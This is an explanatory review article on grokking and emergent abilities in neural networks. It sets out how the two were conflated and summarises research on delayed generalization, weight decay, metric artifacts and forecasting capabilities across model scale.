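# Grokking and emergent abilities in language models, and why they are confused

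## What the two terms mean and how they came to be confused

Grokking and emergent abilities are patterns that researchers have reported in neural networks, the kind of program behind systems such as ChatGPT. In grokking, a network fits its training examples, but only much later in the same training run starts to correctly answer similar examples it has not seen. An emergent ability is one that small language models lack and large ones have. Researchers find grokking by watching one network over time, and emergent abilities by comparing finished models of different sizes. On a chart, performance in both cases stays flat and then suddenly climbs.

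*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) gave delayed generalization its name, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave emergent abilities their usual definition. Writers have confused the two terms since before the second paper appeared.

### The vocabulary

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Training starts from random values. The training program shows the network a batch of examples, measures how far off its answers are, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved those answers. Each update is called a training step. A run can last thousands or millions of steps, and researchers often save copies of the network, called checkpoints, during the run.

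Addition modulo 97 can illustrate the difference between memorization and generalization. Numbers wrap around after 96, as hours do on a clock, so 90 + 10 gives 3, and there are only 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible sums. Researchers might train a network on half of these sums (the training set) and keep the other half back as a held-out set, also called a "validation set" or "test set". A network can memorize the training set by storing each answer separately, in which case it scores perfectly on those sums but no better than chance on the rest. Generalization means answering the held-out sums correctly too, which requires the network to have found some method of adding.

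Researchers can measure a network's performance with a loss or a metric. Networks of this kind assign a probability to every possible answer, and the loss is a continuous measure of how wrong those probabilities are. The loss on one example is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right answer, so if that probability rises from 1% to 30%, the loss falls from about 4.6 to about 1.2. A metric is a rule that turns outputs into a score, and many metrics are all-or-nothing. If the network now gives the right answer 30% but a wrong answer 40%, its top choice is still wrong, so it still scores zero on the "exact match" metric. The loss can therefore improve for a long time while the metric stays flat.

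Scale is the size of a model and of its training. Researchers measure it by the number of parameters, the amount of training data, or the number of computing operations (FLOPs) used in training. These usually grow together, but not always. Wei and colleagues point out that the language model Chinchilla has a quarter as many parameters as the model Gopher but took a similar amount of computing to train.

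### The two definitions side by side

Grokking occurs when a network starts to generalize long after it has fitted its training set, within the same training run. The word comes from Robert Heinlein's 1961 novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, where to grok something is to understand it so completely that the observer becomes part of it. In the best-known run, a network trained by Power and colleagues fitted its training examples in under 1,000 steps but took close to a million to do as well on held-out examples.

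Wei and colleagues define an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models do not. They add that performance stays near random up to some threshold of scale and then rises well above random. In an explainer, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) notes that the one-sentence definition includes neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the paper's claims depend on both.

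Four questions are usually enough to tell which of the two a chart shows:

| Question | Grokking | Emergent ability |
|---|---|---|
| What is on the horizontal axis? | Training steps | Scale, in parameters or FLOPs |
| Does the chart show one model or many? | One network, measured again and again during training | Many models, each measured after its training |
| Had the network already fitted its training set? | Yes, long before the jump | The definition does not ask |
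| What does the test contain? | Held-out examples of the task the network trained on | Usually a task that nobody trained the model for specifically, set in a prompt |

The horizontal axis of a grokking chart could be relabeled in computing operations (FLOPs), a standard measure of scale, because training a network for longer uses more of them. But the chart would still follow one network, with a fixed number of parameters, going over the same few thousand examples. On a chart by Wei and colleagues, a point further to the right is a different model, usually one with more parameters.

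This difference affects how researchers can study a jump. They can compare checkpoints of a grokking network from before, during and after the jump to see how the weights changed. The line between two neighbouring models on a scaling chart doesn't represent any trained models, so researchers have to train another one to find out what happens in between.

The best-known examples of grokking and emergence are easy to mix up because both involve arithmetic. "A network suddenly learned to add" describes both results but leaves out nearly everything that separates them. Power and colleagues trained a network of about 400,000 parameters on arithmetic modulo 97. Each number was an abstract symbol, so the input contained no digits and no hint that one number was larger than another. Wei and colleagues report that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, became able to add and subtract three-digit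 numbers at 13 billion parameters. GPT-3 was trained on ordinary text and tested on problems written in digits, with a couple of worked examples in the prompt. Its weights did not change during the test. It was also more than 30,000 times larger than the grokking network.

Both charts also usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each equal interval marks a tenfold increase, and this can make a long climb look abrupt. In the grokking run just described, held-out accuracy hardly moved before step 100,000 and neared its ceiling around step 1,000,000. That rise took up about nine-tenths of the run's steps but fills only a narrow strip at the right-hand edge of the chart.

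### How writers joined them

The grokking paper appeared at a workshop in 2021 and went online as a preprint on 6 January 2022. Five days later Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at UC Berkeley, published a blog post on abrupt change in AI, inspired by the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different". Steinhardt defined emergence, as quoted by CSET, as "qualitative changes that arise from quantitative increases in scale". He then listed four emergent shifts in the history of AI. Cheap storage made learning from data practical, faster hardware made deep networks practical, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 could pick up new tasks from a few examples in a prompt. The fourth shift was grokking, which he noted was different because the change occurred in a single model as it trained for longer.

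The grouping still mattered to Steinhardt's argument, because he dated the four shifts to roughly 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021 and took the shrinking gaps as a reason to expect more frequent surprises. Grokking fits poorly in that series because the network was tiny, and Power and colleagues stress that anyone can repeat such experiments quickly on a single GPU. So 2021 seems to be when somebody noticed the effect, whereas the earlier dates are when storage or computing power became sufficient. Steinhardt acknowledged that selection and recency had probably shaped the list.

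Wei and colleagues took their general definition from this post, that emergence occurs when quantitative changes in a system produce qualitative changes in its behaviour. Grokking meets that definition, since more steps of the same training turn a network that memorizes into one that generalizes. But they then narrowed the idea to model scale, and all their results concern that narrower definition. Grokking does not meet it, because the model's size does not change, but a reader could take either definition from the same page.

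In the study of complex systems, "emergence" has a still broader sense. CSET explains that a system shows emergence when its overall behaviour is hard to work out from its parts, as with an ant colony or a market. By that standard, everything a neural network can do is emergent, because programmers specify only its structure and training procedure. This sense is legitimate, but it doesn't distinguish grokking from the effects of scale, because it covers both, along with every smooth and unsurprising improvement.

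An early case of the confusion appeared on the forum LessWrong in January 2022, when Dan Elton, who works on AI for medical imaging, published *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, a sceptical essay about the dangers of simply making language models bigger. One section treats "grokking and emergent behavior during scaling" as a single worry. It describes GPT-3's jumps in addition, subtraction and symbol substitution as model size increased, then the grokking experiments, and presents the two together as the reason safety researchers feared surprises from larger models. Elton argued that grokking would be rare, because a network can reach perfect accuracy only if its design can carry out the exact algorithm and training happens to find it. He cited an experiment in which networks mostly failed to learn the rules of Conway's Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid.

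Even if that argument is right, it is little reason to worry less about scaling, because a language model can go from useless to useful at a task without ever learning the exact algorithm. Most of the scores that worried people showed this kind of improvement. Division modulo 97 is the grokking paper's leading example, yet Elton also wrote that division was "notably absent" from the paper and hinted that it might be too hard for networks of this type.

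A commenter raised the main objection under the heading "Axes Matter!", writing that grokking appears on charts of performance against training steps, while the results under discussion came from many different models plotted by size. The commenter added that grokking involves a gap between training and held-out performance, which benchmark scores for language models do not display, and that some jumps may come from unforgiving metrics. If an agent has to cross a bridge and any misstep ends the attempt, recording only whether it reached the far side will show a sudden change even when the distance it covers increases steadily.

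Elton conceded the point, replying that he should have separated the two analyses and was "guilty of actually conflating the two phenomena" in some of his thinking. He still suspected a link, because larger models might grok more readily. In the same reply he apparently conflated the two again, praising the commenter's remark about fragile metrics being more likely to "show Grokking", although that remark had been about benchmark scores.

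Press coverage has mostly been subtler. MIT Technology Review's March 2024 article *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* opens with the grokking experiments and reports that the researchers "trained a language model to add two numbers". The phrase is technically defensible, since the network was a small transformer, the same type of network that large language models use. But it had never processed a sentence, and most readers will picture something like ChatGPT. The article calls grokking one of several odd phenomena, then turns immediately to the largest models, which "seem to behave in ways textbook math says they shouldn't". It does explain later that researchers study small models as stand-ins for large ones and cannot always tell whether the resulting theories hold for the large ones.

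Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, from April 2024, begins by remarking that as networks get bigger "their abilities explode". Two sentences later it introduces grokking as a recent discovery about "these systems". Its main account is accurate. It describes a small network that researchers left running by mistake, and near the end it cautions that researchers had so far studied "only extremely small networks". Both magazines mention grokking and emergent abilities close together without stating that they are the same thing, and a reader who stops after the opening paragraphs could easily conclude that grokking happens to networks as they grow.

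The same thing happens in less formal writing. Strad, a blogger on the Effective Altruism Forum, introduces grokking right after observing that models learn general concepts "especially as their size increases". Strad then summarises the grokking paper, which did not compare models of different sizes. The vocabulary also overlaps in research titles. The *‘grokking (NN)’ directory*, a bibliography on gwern.net, includes a 2024 paper called *Emergent Properties With Repeated Examples* and another that proposes a unified view of grokking and emergent abilities. These examples don't show how common the confusion is.

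Some researchers deliberately classify grokking as a form of emergence. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, calls the definition by Wei and colleagues "too phenomenological", meaning that it describes the shape of a curve and ignores what happens inside the network. If people had only ever built large models, he argues, they could not call an ability emergent by comparison with small models, yet the abilities would still exist and have causes. He also draws on physics, where sudden changes of state depend on a critical quantity such as temperature and not simply on the number of particles. On this view, scale is one route to emergence, and grokking, which he describes as "not dependent on scaling", is another.

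This position is coherent, and under the broad definition grokking is a kind of emergence. The mistake is to use evidence about one phenomenon to settle a question about the other. Havlík comes close to this when he concludes from grokking that sudden changes in model capabilities have causes besides the number of parameters. That is true of a small network learning modular arithmetic, but it doesn't explain why GPT-3 could add three-digit numbers at 13 billion parameters and not below.

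Practical findings about one do not carry over to the other either. Power and colleagues found that weight decay, a penalty that pushes a network's weights towards zero, more than halved the data their network needed compared with most other adjustments they tried. This does not show that weight decay would give a small language model the abilities of a large one. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many emergent abilities are a product of all-or-nothing metrics. Even if they are right about language models, their argument does not explain away grokking, because the delay also appears in the loss. In the division experiment, the held-out loss rose until about step 100,000 before it began to fall.

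## What small training runs show about grokking

### The original experiments

Power and colleagues trained small networks to fill in the blanks of a table that lists the result of an operation for every pair of inputs, a task they compare to a Sudoku puzzle. In division modulo 97, the answer to x ÷ y is the number that, when multiplied by y, leaves a remainder of x after division by 97. Division by zero has no answer, so the table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries. The researchers trained on a random half of these and tested on the rest. Their network was a transformer with two layers and a width of 128, meaning it represented each symbol as a list of 128 numbers.

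Power and colleagues designed this run as an extreme case, to show how late generalization can begin. They turned off weight decay and allowed a million steps, and generalization took close to that long. By comparison, they gave most of their networks 100,000 steps and used weight decay.

The wait depends heavily on the amount of training data. Power and colleagues measured this on a different table, made from the 120 ways to reorder five objects. Given two reorderings, the network had to name the one with the same effect as doing both in turn. When the training set held 25–30% of this table, each cut of 1% lengthened the median wait by 40–50%, so five cuts would multiply it by between five and eight. Fitting the training set still took only 1,000 to 10,000 steps. With plenty of data, training and held-out accuracy rose almost together.

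The networks did not always generalize. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they only memorized the training examples within the steps allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table. They generalized on another rule, which switches between division and subtraction depending on whether y is odd.

### The algorithm behind the jump

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one grokked network was computing. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and a strong weight decay. The network had learned to add by rotating around a circle, much as a person adds hours on a clock:

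1. It turns each number a into an angle, 2πka/113, where k is a fixed whole number called a frequency. It represents the angle by its sine and cosine.
2. It combines the sines and cosines of the two inputs using school trigonometry, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. This gives the angle for a + b. The wrap-around at 113 takes care of itself, because a full turn leads back to the start.
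3. For every candidate answer c, it computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). This reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct answer.
4. It adds up the results for five different frequencies. With a single frequency, the closest wrong answer would still score 0.998. Five frequencies all peak at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

Nobody programmed this method into the network. To check that the network relied on it, Nanda and colleagues deleted the five frequencies from its outputs, and performance fell to chance. When they deleted everything else instead, the loss improved by 70%.

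Once the researchers knew the final algorithm, they could look for traces of it in earlier checkpoints. Up to about step 1,400, the network memorized the training sums, and the five frequencies played no part. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, it relied increasingly on rotation, even for sums it had already memorized. Held-out accuracy stayed low because the remains of memorization still interfered with the answers to unseen sums. From step 9,400 to step 14,000, weight decay removed those remains, and held-out accuracy jumped. The sudden rise followed about 8,000 steps of gradual change that did not show up in accuracy or the ordinary loss.

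### Why the general solution comes late

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) gives the most developed account of why a network keeps changing after it already answers every training example correctly. A "circuit" here is a part of the network that carries out one method of getting answers.

The network finds a memorizing circuit first, because that is quicker to learn. Its loss can still fall after that, because the loss depends on confidence as well as correctness, and larger weights produce more confident answers. But weight decay penalizes large weights. A general circuit can reach the same confidence with smaller weights, because one rule covers every example, while a memorizing circuit needs something extra for each one. Training therefore strengthens the general circuit as it slowly forms and weakens the memorizing one.

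Varma and colleagues tested this logic in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one that generalized and one that memorized. Training could adjust the strength of each. Grokking occurred when the general table was slower to learn but needed smaller weights. When both tables were equally quick to learn, generalization was not delayed, and when the general table needed larger weights, the simulation never generalized.

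The account also predicts that memorization becomes less efficient as the training set grows, while the efficiency of a general rule stays the same. The two should therefore be equally efficient at some critical dataset size. Varma and colleagues reasoned that a grokked network would lose its ability to generalize if they continued its training on a much smaller dataset, and it did ("ungrokking"). Near the critical size they expected delayed but incomplete generalization, and found a network that levelled off at 83% held-out accuracy ("semi-grokking"). Nobody had reported either behaviour before, so these results are better evidence than an explanation fitted to already known curves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, still presents competition between circuits as an explanation of grokking.

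### Weight decay and the length of the delay

Weight decay helps networks grok. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports that nearly all the configurations tested grokked at a weight decay of 1.0 or more, but fewer than 60% did at 0.1. Weight decay isn't always necessary, though, because the division run grokked without it. The networks of Nanda and colleagues did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularization (any technique that discourages overfitting). One possible reason for the difference is that the optimizer, or the noise from training on small batches, sometimes has a similar effect to regularization.

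Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, show that the delay can arise without such pressure. They analyse a model simple enough to solve with equations. Each example has one faint input that always reveals the correct label, and hundreds of random inputs that reveal nothing. The model quickly fits most of the training labels through chance patterns in the random inputs. It learns to use the informative input much more slowly, at a rate that depends on that input's strength, ε, so held-out accuracy rises later.

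Weight decay can even prevent generalization in this model. The model's final weight on the informative input is 1 − λ/(εq), or zero if that is negative, where λ is the weight decay and q is roughly the share of the training labels that the random inputs cannot account for. If λ is at least εq, the model never learns to use the informative input.

Researchers have also disagreed about how grokking relates to the weight norm, a measure of the overall size of a network's weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). Some had found that networks grok when the norm falls to a particular value, while others had seen networks grok as it rose. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. They trained small networks on addition modulo 59, which normally grokked when the norm reached about 55. They then held the norm at a chosen level by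 rescaling the weights after every step.

The networks grokked at every norm tried, but the median wait rose from 1,492 steps at 85% of the usual norm to 4,077 at 100%, 13,426 at 115% and 27,925 at 130%. Over most of this range, the wait roughly doubled with each extra 10% of norm. A large norm therefore delays grokking but doesn't prevent it. At 130%, no network had grokked by step 20,000. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier report of theirs had mistaken such a delay for a failure to grok. Other reports of networks that "failed to grok" may contain the same mistake.

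*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (Mehendale and Chopra, 2026) studied effective rank, which measures the simplicity of a weight matrix rather than the size of its weights. It is roughly the number of independent directions that the matrix uses. Earlier work had found that effective rank falls around the time of the jump in held-out accuracy, and some researchers had proposed that pressure to reduce it causes grokking. In the study, 29 transformers trained on addition modulo 97 all memorized the training set by step 250, but they reached 95% held-out accuracy between steps 6,500 and 21,000. Effective rank usually began to fall while held-out accuracy was already rising, and it fell fastest about 900 steps after accuracy reached 95%.

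Timing alone cannot show whether compression causes grokking, so Mehendale and Chopra also forced some networks to have a low rank from the start. If compression were the cause, these networks should have grokked sooner. Instead, limiting the rank of one matrix left the delay before grokking unchanged or lengthened it, and limiting another stopped 15 of 20 networks from grokking within the 25,000 steps allowed. They conclude that compression is a sign of grokking, not its cause. They also trained a simpler network without the transformer's attention mechanism, which grokked after about 12,700 steps with no weight decay and 13,400 with a weight decay of 0.1.

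### Whether the metric creates the effect

Grokking charts usually show accuracy, an all-or-nothing metric of the kind that Schaeffer and colleagues blame for many emergent abilities. In at least one setting, the metric creates the jump. In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) trained a linear model to copy another linear model, and counted an answer as correct if its error fell below a fixed threshold. The training and held-out losses both fell smoothly, but the held-out loss lagged. When the model has nine inputs for every ten training examples, the held-out loss late in training is about 380 times the training loss, according to their formula. Training accuracy therefore rose long before held-out accuracy, although the model didn't change abruptly when either loss crossed the threshold.

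Even there, the metric explains only the suddenness, because the lag also appears in the losses. The division run is stronger evidence, because its held-out loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell. By that continuous measure, the network was getting worse for most of that period. When loss rises while accuracy stays flat, a network is usually becoming more confident in its wrong answers. The held-out loss also dropped suddenly in the addition network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed, and they found smooth progress only with measures based on the algorithm the network had learned.

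Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that grokking often looks less striking on a plot of the loss. That is a fair criticism of how dramatic the charts look, but a more gradual improvement can still come very late in training.

### Grokking without arithmetic or neural networks

Grokking requires neither a large model nor language. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it in tasks where it does not normally occur, by using little training data and unusually large starting weights. To train a network to recognize handwritten digits, they used only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. They took a similar approach with film reviews and the properties of molecules. The film-review network, with starting weights six times the normal size, fitted its training set within 100 steps and began to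 generalize at around step 1,000. The change was less sharp than in arithmetic, and grokking did not occur in any of the three tasks with normal starting weights.

They also almost eliminated the delay on an arithmetic task by keeping the weight norm small throughout training. In their account, a network with large weights can fit a small training set in many ways, most of which do not generalize. If weight decay is the only force shrinking the weights, the delay is inversely proportional to the weight decay.

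Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in much older statistical methods. Their linear regression example is contrived, with two training points, three misleading extra inputs and starting weights chosen to disfavor the useful input. But they also saw grokking with the usual starting settings in Gaussian processes, which make predictions from the similarity between examples. In both cases, grokking vanished when they removed the penalty on complexity. They also lengthened the delay before small neural networks generalized by adding random digits to each example, which the network had to learn to ignore.

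These models have no competing circuits, so the account by Varma and colleagues, in which weight decay favors one circuit over another, cannot explain every case. In all the cases, the model learns to fit its training data faster than it learns whatever makes it generalize. Different mechanisms can cause that gap, and the shape of the curve alone does not show which one did.

### How far the findings reach

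Explanations of these networks are unusually convincing because researchers can test the networks on every possible input and sometimes work out their entire method. Researchers can't do this with large models. Nanda and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept for understanding emergent behaviour, which they take to include changes over training steps. But they caution that larger models use many circuits to solve much harder problems, and that their own measures apply only to small networks on one task. They also could not predict when a jump would happen.

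Some findings do not carry over from one small network to another. Truong and colleagues found that the total weight norm lost most of its effect on the delay when they added layer normalization, a component that rescales signals inside a network and that most language models include in some form. The delay also depends on scarce data. When Nanda and colleagues trained on 60% or more of the sums modulo 113, the network generalized without a delay. There was also no delay when they trained on 30% of the sums modulo 401, which is about 48,000 examples, compared with about 3,800 for the same share of the sums modulo 113.

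Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that grokking is mostly limited to small algorithmic datasets and is not a practical concern when training the most advanced models. Other researchers claim to have found it in language models, and training small models on arithmetic cannot settle that disagreement. Following a single network through training also cannot show that a smaller one would have lacked the same ability.

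## What comparisons across model sizes show about emergent abilities

### The original evidence

In a 2022 survey, Wei and colleagues collected published scores for several families of language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA, and plotted them against the amount of computing used to train each model. The main chart has a separate point for each model and covers eight tests on which scores jump at some threshold of scale.

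One of these tests covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on it until about 2 × 10²² FLOPs of training (13 billion parameters), and LaMDA models until about 10²³ FLOPs (68 billion parameters). On MMLU, a set of questions from 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer scored no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

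The threshold is the point where scores first rise above the floor, and performance there can still be far from competent. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of later work, reports accuracy on three-digit addition alone as 1% with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. Most of the increase comes between the last two models, the larger of which has about 13 times as many parameters as the smaller.

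Wei and colleagues caution that the scale at which an ability emerges is not fixed. PaLM, a later Google model, beat chance with 62 billion parameters on 14 tasks where LaMDA had failed with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion. This version of PaLM also took less computation to train, so better data or design may explain its advantage. On a test of word meanings, the largest GPT-3 scored at chance, and its developers suggested that the network's design might be the reason. PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and without the redesign they had proposed.

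"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (2022) measured the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks where scores jumped at a certain model size. The loss improved with size even among small models whose scores were flat. But it did not explain why the scores jumped at that size, or make it possible to predict the size in advance.

### The argument about metrics

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that many of the jumps come from the choice of metric. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word or a few digits. Suppose the model gets each token right with probability p. If errors are independent, it gets an answer of L tokens completely right with probability p^L. Here is what happens to a five-token answer as p rises:

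| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.05 |

The middle column is the exact-match score, which stays low at first and then rises sharply. The right-hand column approximates the edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or change to correct the answer. It falls in proportion to the rise in p. Schaeffer and colleagues assume for illustration that the loss per token falls smoothly as models grow, which makes p rise smoothly too. They acknowledge that errors are not independent, so the formula is an approximation.

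"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the scoring method causes the apparent jumps in ability, using four GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Rescoring the same answers by edit distance, which gives partial credit, replaced the jumps with fairly steady improvement. The paper also used more test questions, because a 100-question test cannot distinguish an accuracy of 0.1% from zero. On the larger tests, even the smallest model scored above chance, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as p^L, where p is the probability of getting each token right and L is the number of tokens.

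Berti and colleagues object that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. The sum 4237 + 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 is one edit away but off by 7,000. They are right that edit distance doesn't measure how close an answer is numerically, but it can still reveal progress that exact match hides. Their stronger objection is that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the results of the larger tests on a logarithmic vertical axis, where a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% looks gentle. The extra questions in those tests show that small models scored above zero, but the last increase in accuracy is still large.

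The second test used published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that was the source of many claimed emergent abilities. Two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice grade, accounted for over 92% of the claims in a hand-labelled list. Most of BIG-Bench's 39 metrics produced none. This fits the argument, although the percentage would be easier to interpret if we also knew how often BIG-Bench uses each metric.

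Schaeffer and colleagues also searched for jumps automatically, using a score that compares a model family's total improvement with the typical step between neighbouring models. Berti and colleagues report that the cutoff was 100, which they consider too strict. By their calculation, four models with accuracies of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would score 8.5.

The p^L formula does not explain jumps on multiple-choice questions, because the model makes only one choice. Wei and colleagues had already noted that jumps on such tasks could not come from a lack of partial credit for long answers. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice grading has its own threshold. With two options, if the probability of the right one rises from 45% to 55%, the grade goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which here is the squared difference between that probability and 1, only improves from about 0.30 to 0.20.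 When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared. However, Berti and colleagues note that this covered just three tasks, one of which had not shown a jump under the original scoring.

For the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image-processing networks. In one family of networks, which compressed photographs and rebuilt them, the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to rebuild images seemed to appear suddenly in larger networks. They produced a similar jump with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network identified several in a row.

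These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model. Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly leave open whether language models can have emergent abilities.

Much of the later disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether the change is sharp, whether it was predictable, and whether it matters to the model's users.

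### Whether the change is sharp

Some jumps remain even when researchers award partial credit. Berti and colleagues cite a jump in French-to-English translation scores on BLEU, a metric that counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because BLEU is far from smooth. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, a slight increase in the error rate per token made the BLEU score drop sharply.

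Better evidence comes from experiments by Gu and colleagues (2025), which Berti and colleagues describe. They trained models on a large amount of web text mixed with a small set of invented biographies. Below a critical model size, or a critical share of biographies, the models learned almost none of the biographical facts, even after seeing each one thousands of times. The transitions also appeared in the held-out loss, so an all-or-nothing metric cannot be the cause. Gu and colleagues attribute them to limited capacity. A small model reduces its loss most by using its capacity for general text, and the biographies become worth learning only once the model is large enough or the facts are common enough.

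Chance can also make a curve look sharp. Developers usually train one model of each size, from a single random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random choices in training. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many models of the same size with different seeds. On some tasks, the models split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed, and the probability of success rose smoothly with size. If that probability went from 10% to 50% to 90% over three sizes, a developer with one model of each size might well see two failures and then a success, and conclude that the ability had appeared at the third size.

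The two groups did not merge when Zhao and colleagues switched to a continuous loss, so the choice of metric alone does not explain the split. For counting and addition, they trained 200 to 250 small networks per size. For language, they partly reset two existing models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and trained them further with 80 seeds. Training hundreds of large models from scratch would cost too much, so nobody knows how far luck explains the jumps in GPT-3 or LaMDA.

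For at least one task, there is a mathematical argument that small models must fail. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (Muşat, 2024) studies questions such as "a = 3. b = a. c = b. c = ?", which require the model to follow a chain of D links without writing down any intermediate steps. Information moves between positions in the text only through the network's layers. Under simplifying assumptions, each layer can at most triple the length of chain that one position has gathered, so a model needs at least log₃(2D) layers. A chain of five links requires three layers, and a chain of 14 requires four.

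Muşat calls this a very strong counterargument to the mirage claim. It shows that, under those assumptions, an ability can be truly absent below a certain size, whatever the metric, because the answer never reaches the place where it is needed. But the bound grows too slowly to explain the published thresholds. Twelve layers satisfy it for chains of about 265,000 links, though Muşat expects the real requirement to be higher. Depth was also not enough in the experiments, where networks with up to eight layers all failed on chains of three links unless their training also rewarded them for the intermediate links.

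Other evidence suggests gradual change. Berti and colleagues describe an analysis by Sun and Wang (2025) of two snapshots of a public leaderboard, with 1,186 and 4,569 models. None of the 12 benchmarks showed a sharp transition. But the leaderboard mixes models with different designs and training data, and if each model family had its own threshold, the average across families would still rise gradually.

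Averages can also create a jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, warns that a benchmark may combine easy questions on which larger models temporarily get worse with hard questions on which they improve. The overall score then stays flat until both groups improve together. Berti and colleagues report that Wu and Lo (2024) found such opposing trends in MMLU. Before claiming emergence, the text recommends splitting the questions by difficulty, using a continuous score, and removing the worked examples from the prompt. The examples matter because they may account for much of the apparent ability. Berti and colleagues note that when Lu and colleagues (2023) removed them, emergent abilities disappeared on all but two of 22 tasks.

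Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, argue that a jump in accuracy isn't enough to establish emergence, and that emergence doesn't require one. They write that in the science of complex systems, a property is emergent when a system reorganizes so that a simpler description is enough to predict its behaviour. For example, engineers can use water's pressure and total mass to predict how it flows, without tracking molecules.

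They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

- **Scaling:** adding components produces a new organization that has a simpler description.
- **Criticality:** the system reorganizes rapidly, as in a phase transition.
- **Compression:** the model uses compressed internal representations.
- **Novel bases:** it discovers a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities.
- **Generalization:** it can use what it learned on one task to solve others.

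By this standard, GPT-3's addition scores are surprising, but they do not show emergence unless someone finds the mechanism behind them. Berti and colleagues adopt a similar test, and say that most of the 137 abilities Wei listed have not been tested this way. This definition is stricter than the one Wei and colleagues chose, so failing to meet it does not make their observations wrong.

### Whether anyone could have predicted it

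Researchers can sometimes estimate where a sharp change will occur. Gu and colleagues found that a model learns a fact abruptly once the fact appears often enough in the training data, and that this threshold falls as a power of the model's size. Doubling the size more than halves the threshold. They confirmed the pattern with facts from Wikipedia.

A gradual change can also be hard to predict. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that on only 18 of them (39%) did performance improve smoothly and predictably as the loss on general text fell. The other 28 showed five irregular patterns. One was the sudden breakthrough of an emergent ability, but on some tasks larger models got worse or showed no trend. The pattern could also depend on the setup. Performance on one common-sense test improved smoothly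 in one study but rose and fell in another that used fewer answer choices.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, conclude from the literature that choosing a metric carefully removes some but not all of the irregularity. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) similarly states that accuracy often follows simple laws in controlled experiments but frequently does not in realistic settings. Results on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast partly because they also depend on the wrong options.

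In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test of forecasting across model sizes. When small models all score zero, there is no trend to extrapolate, so they made the questions easier until small models could answer some of them. They did this by showing the model the beginning of a worked solution, showing it the whole solution with some words hidden, or letting a stronger model influence the choice of each token.

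Van Adrichem and colleagues used partial solutions as hints to test a family of models, trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ FLOPs, on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Without hints, the models scored near zero until 10²² FLOPs. When they were shown half the words of the solution, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs upwards scored above 7%. Accuracy rose smoothly with both hint size and model scale, and an increase in either could substitute for an increase in the other. The researchers could therefore fit a single S-shaped curve to all the results and use it to predict how a large model would score without a hint.

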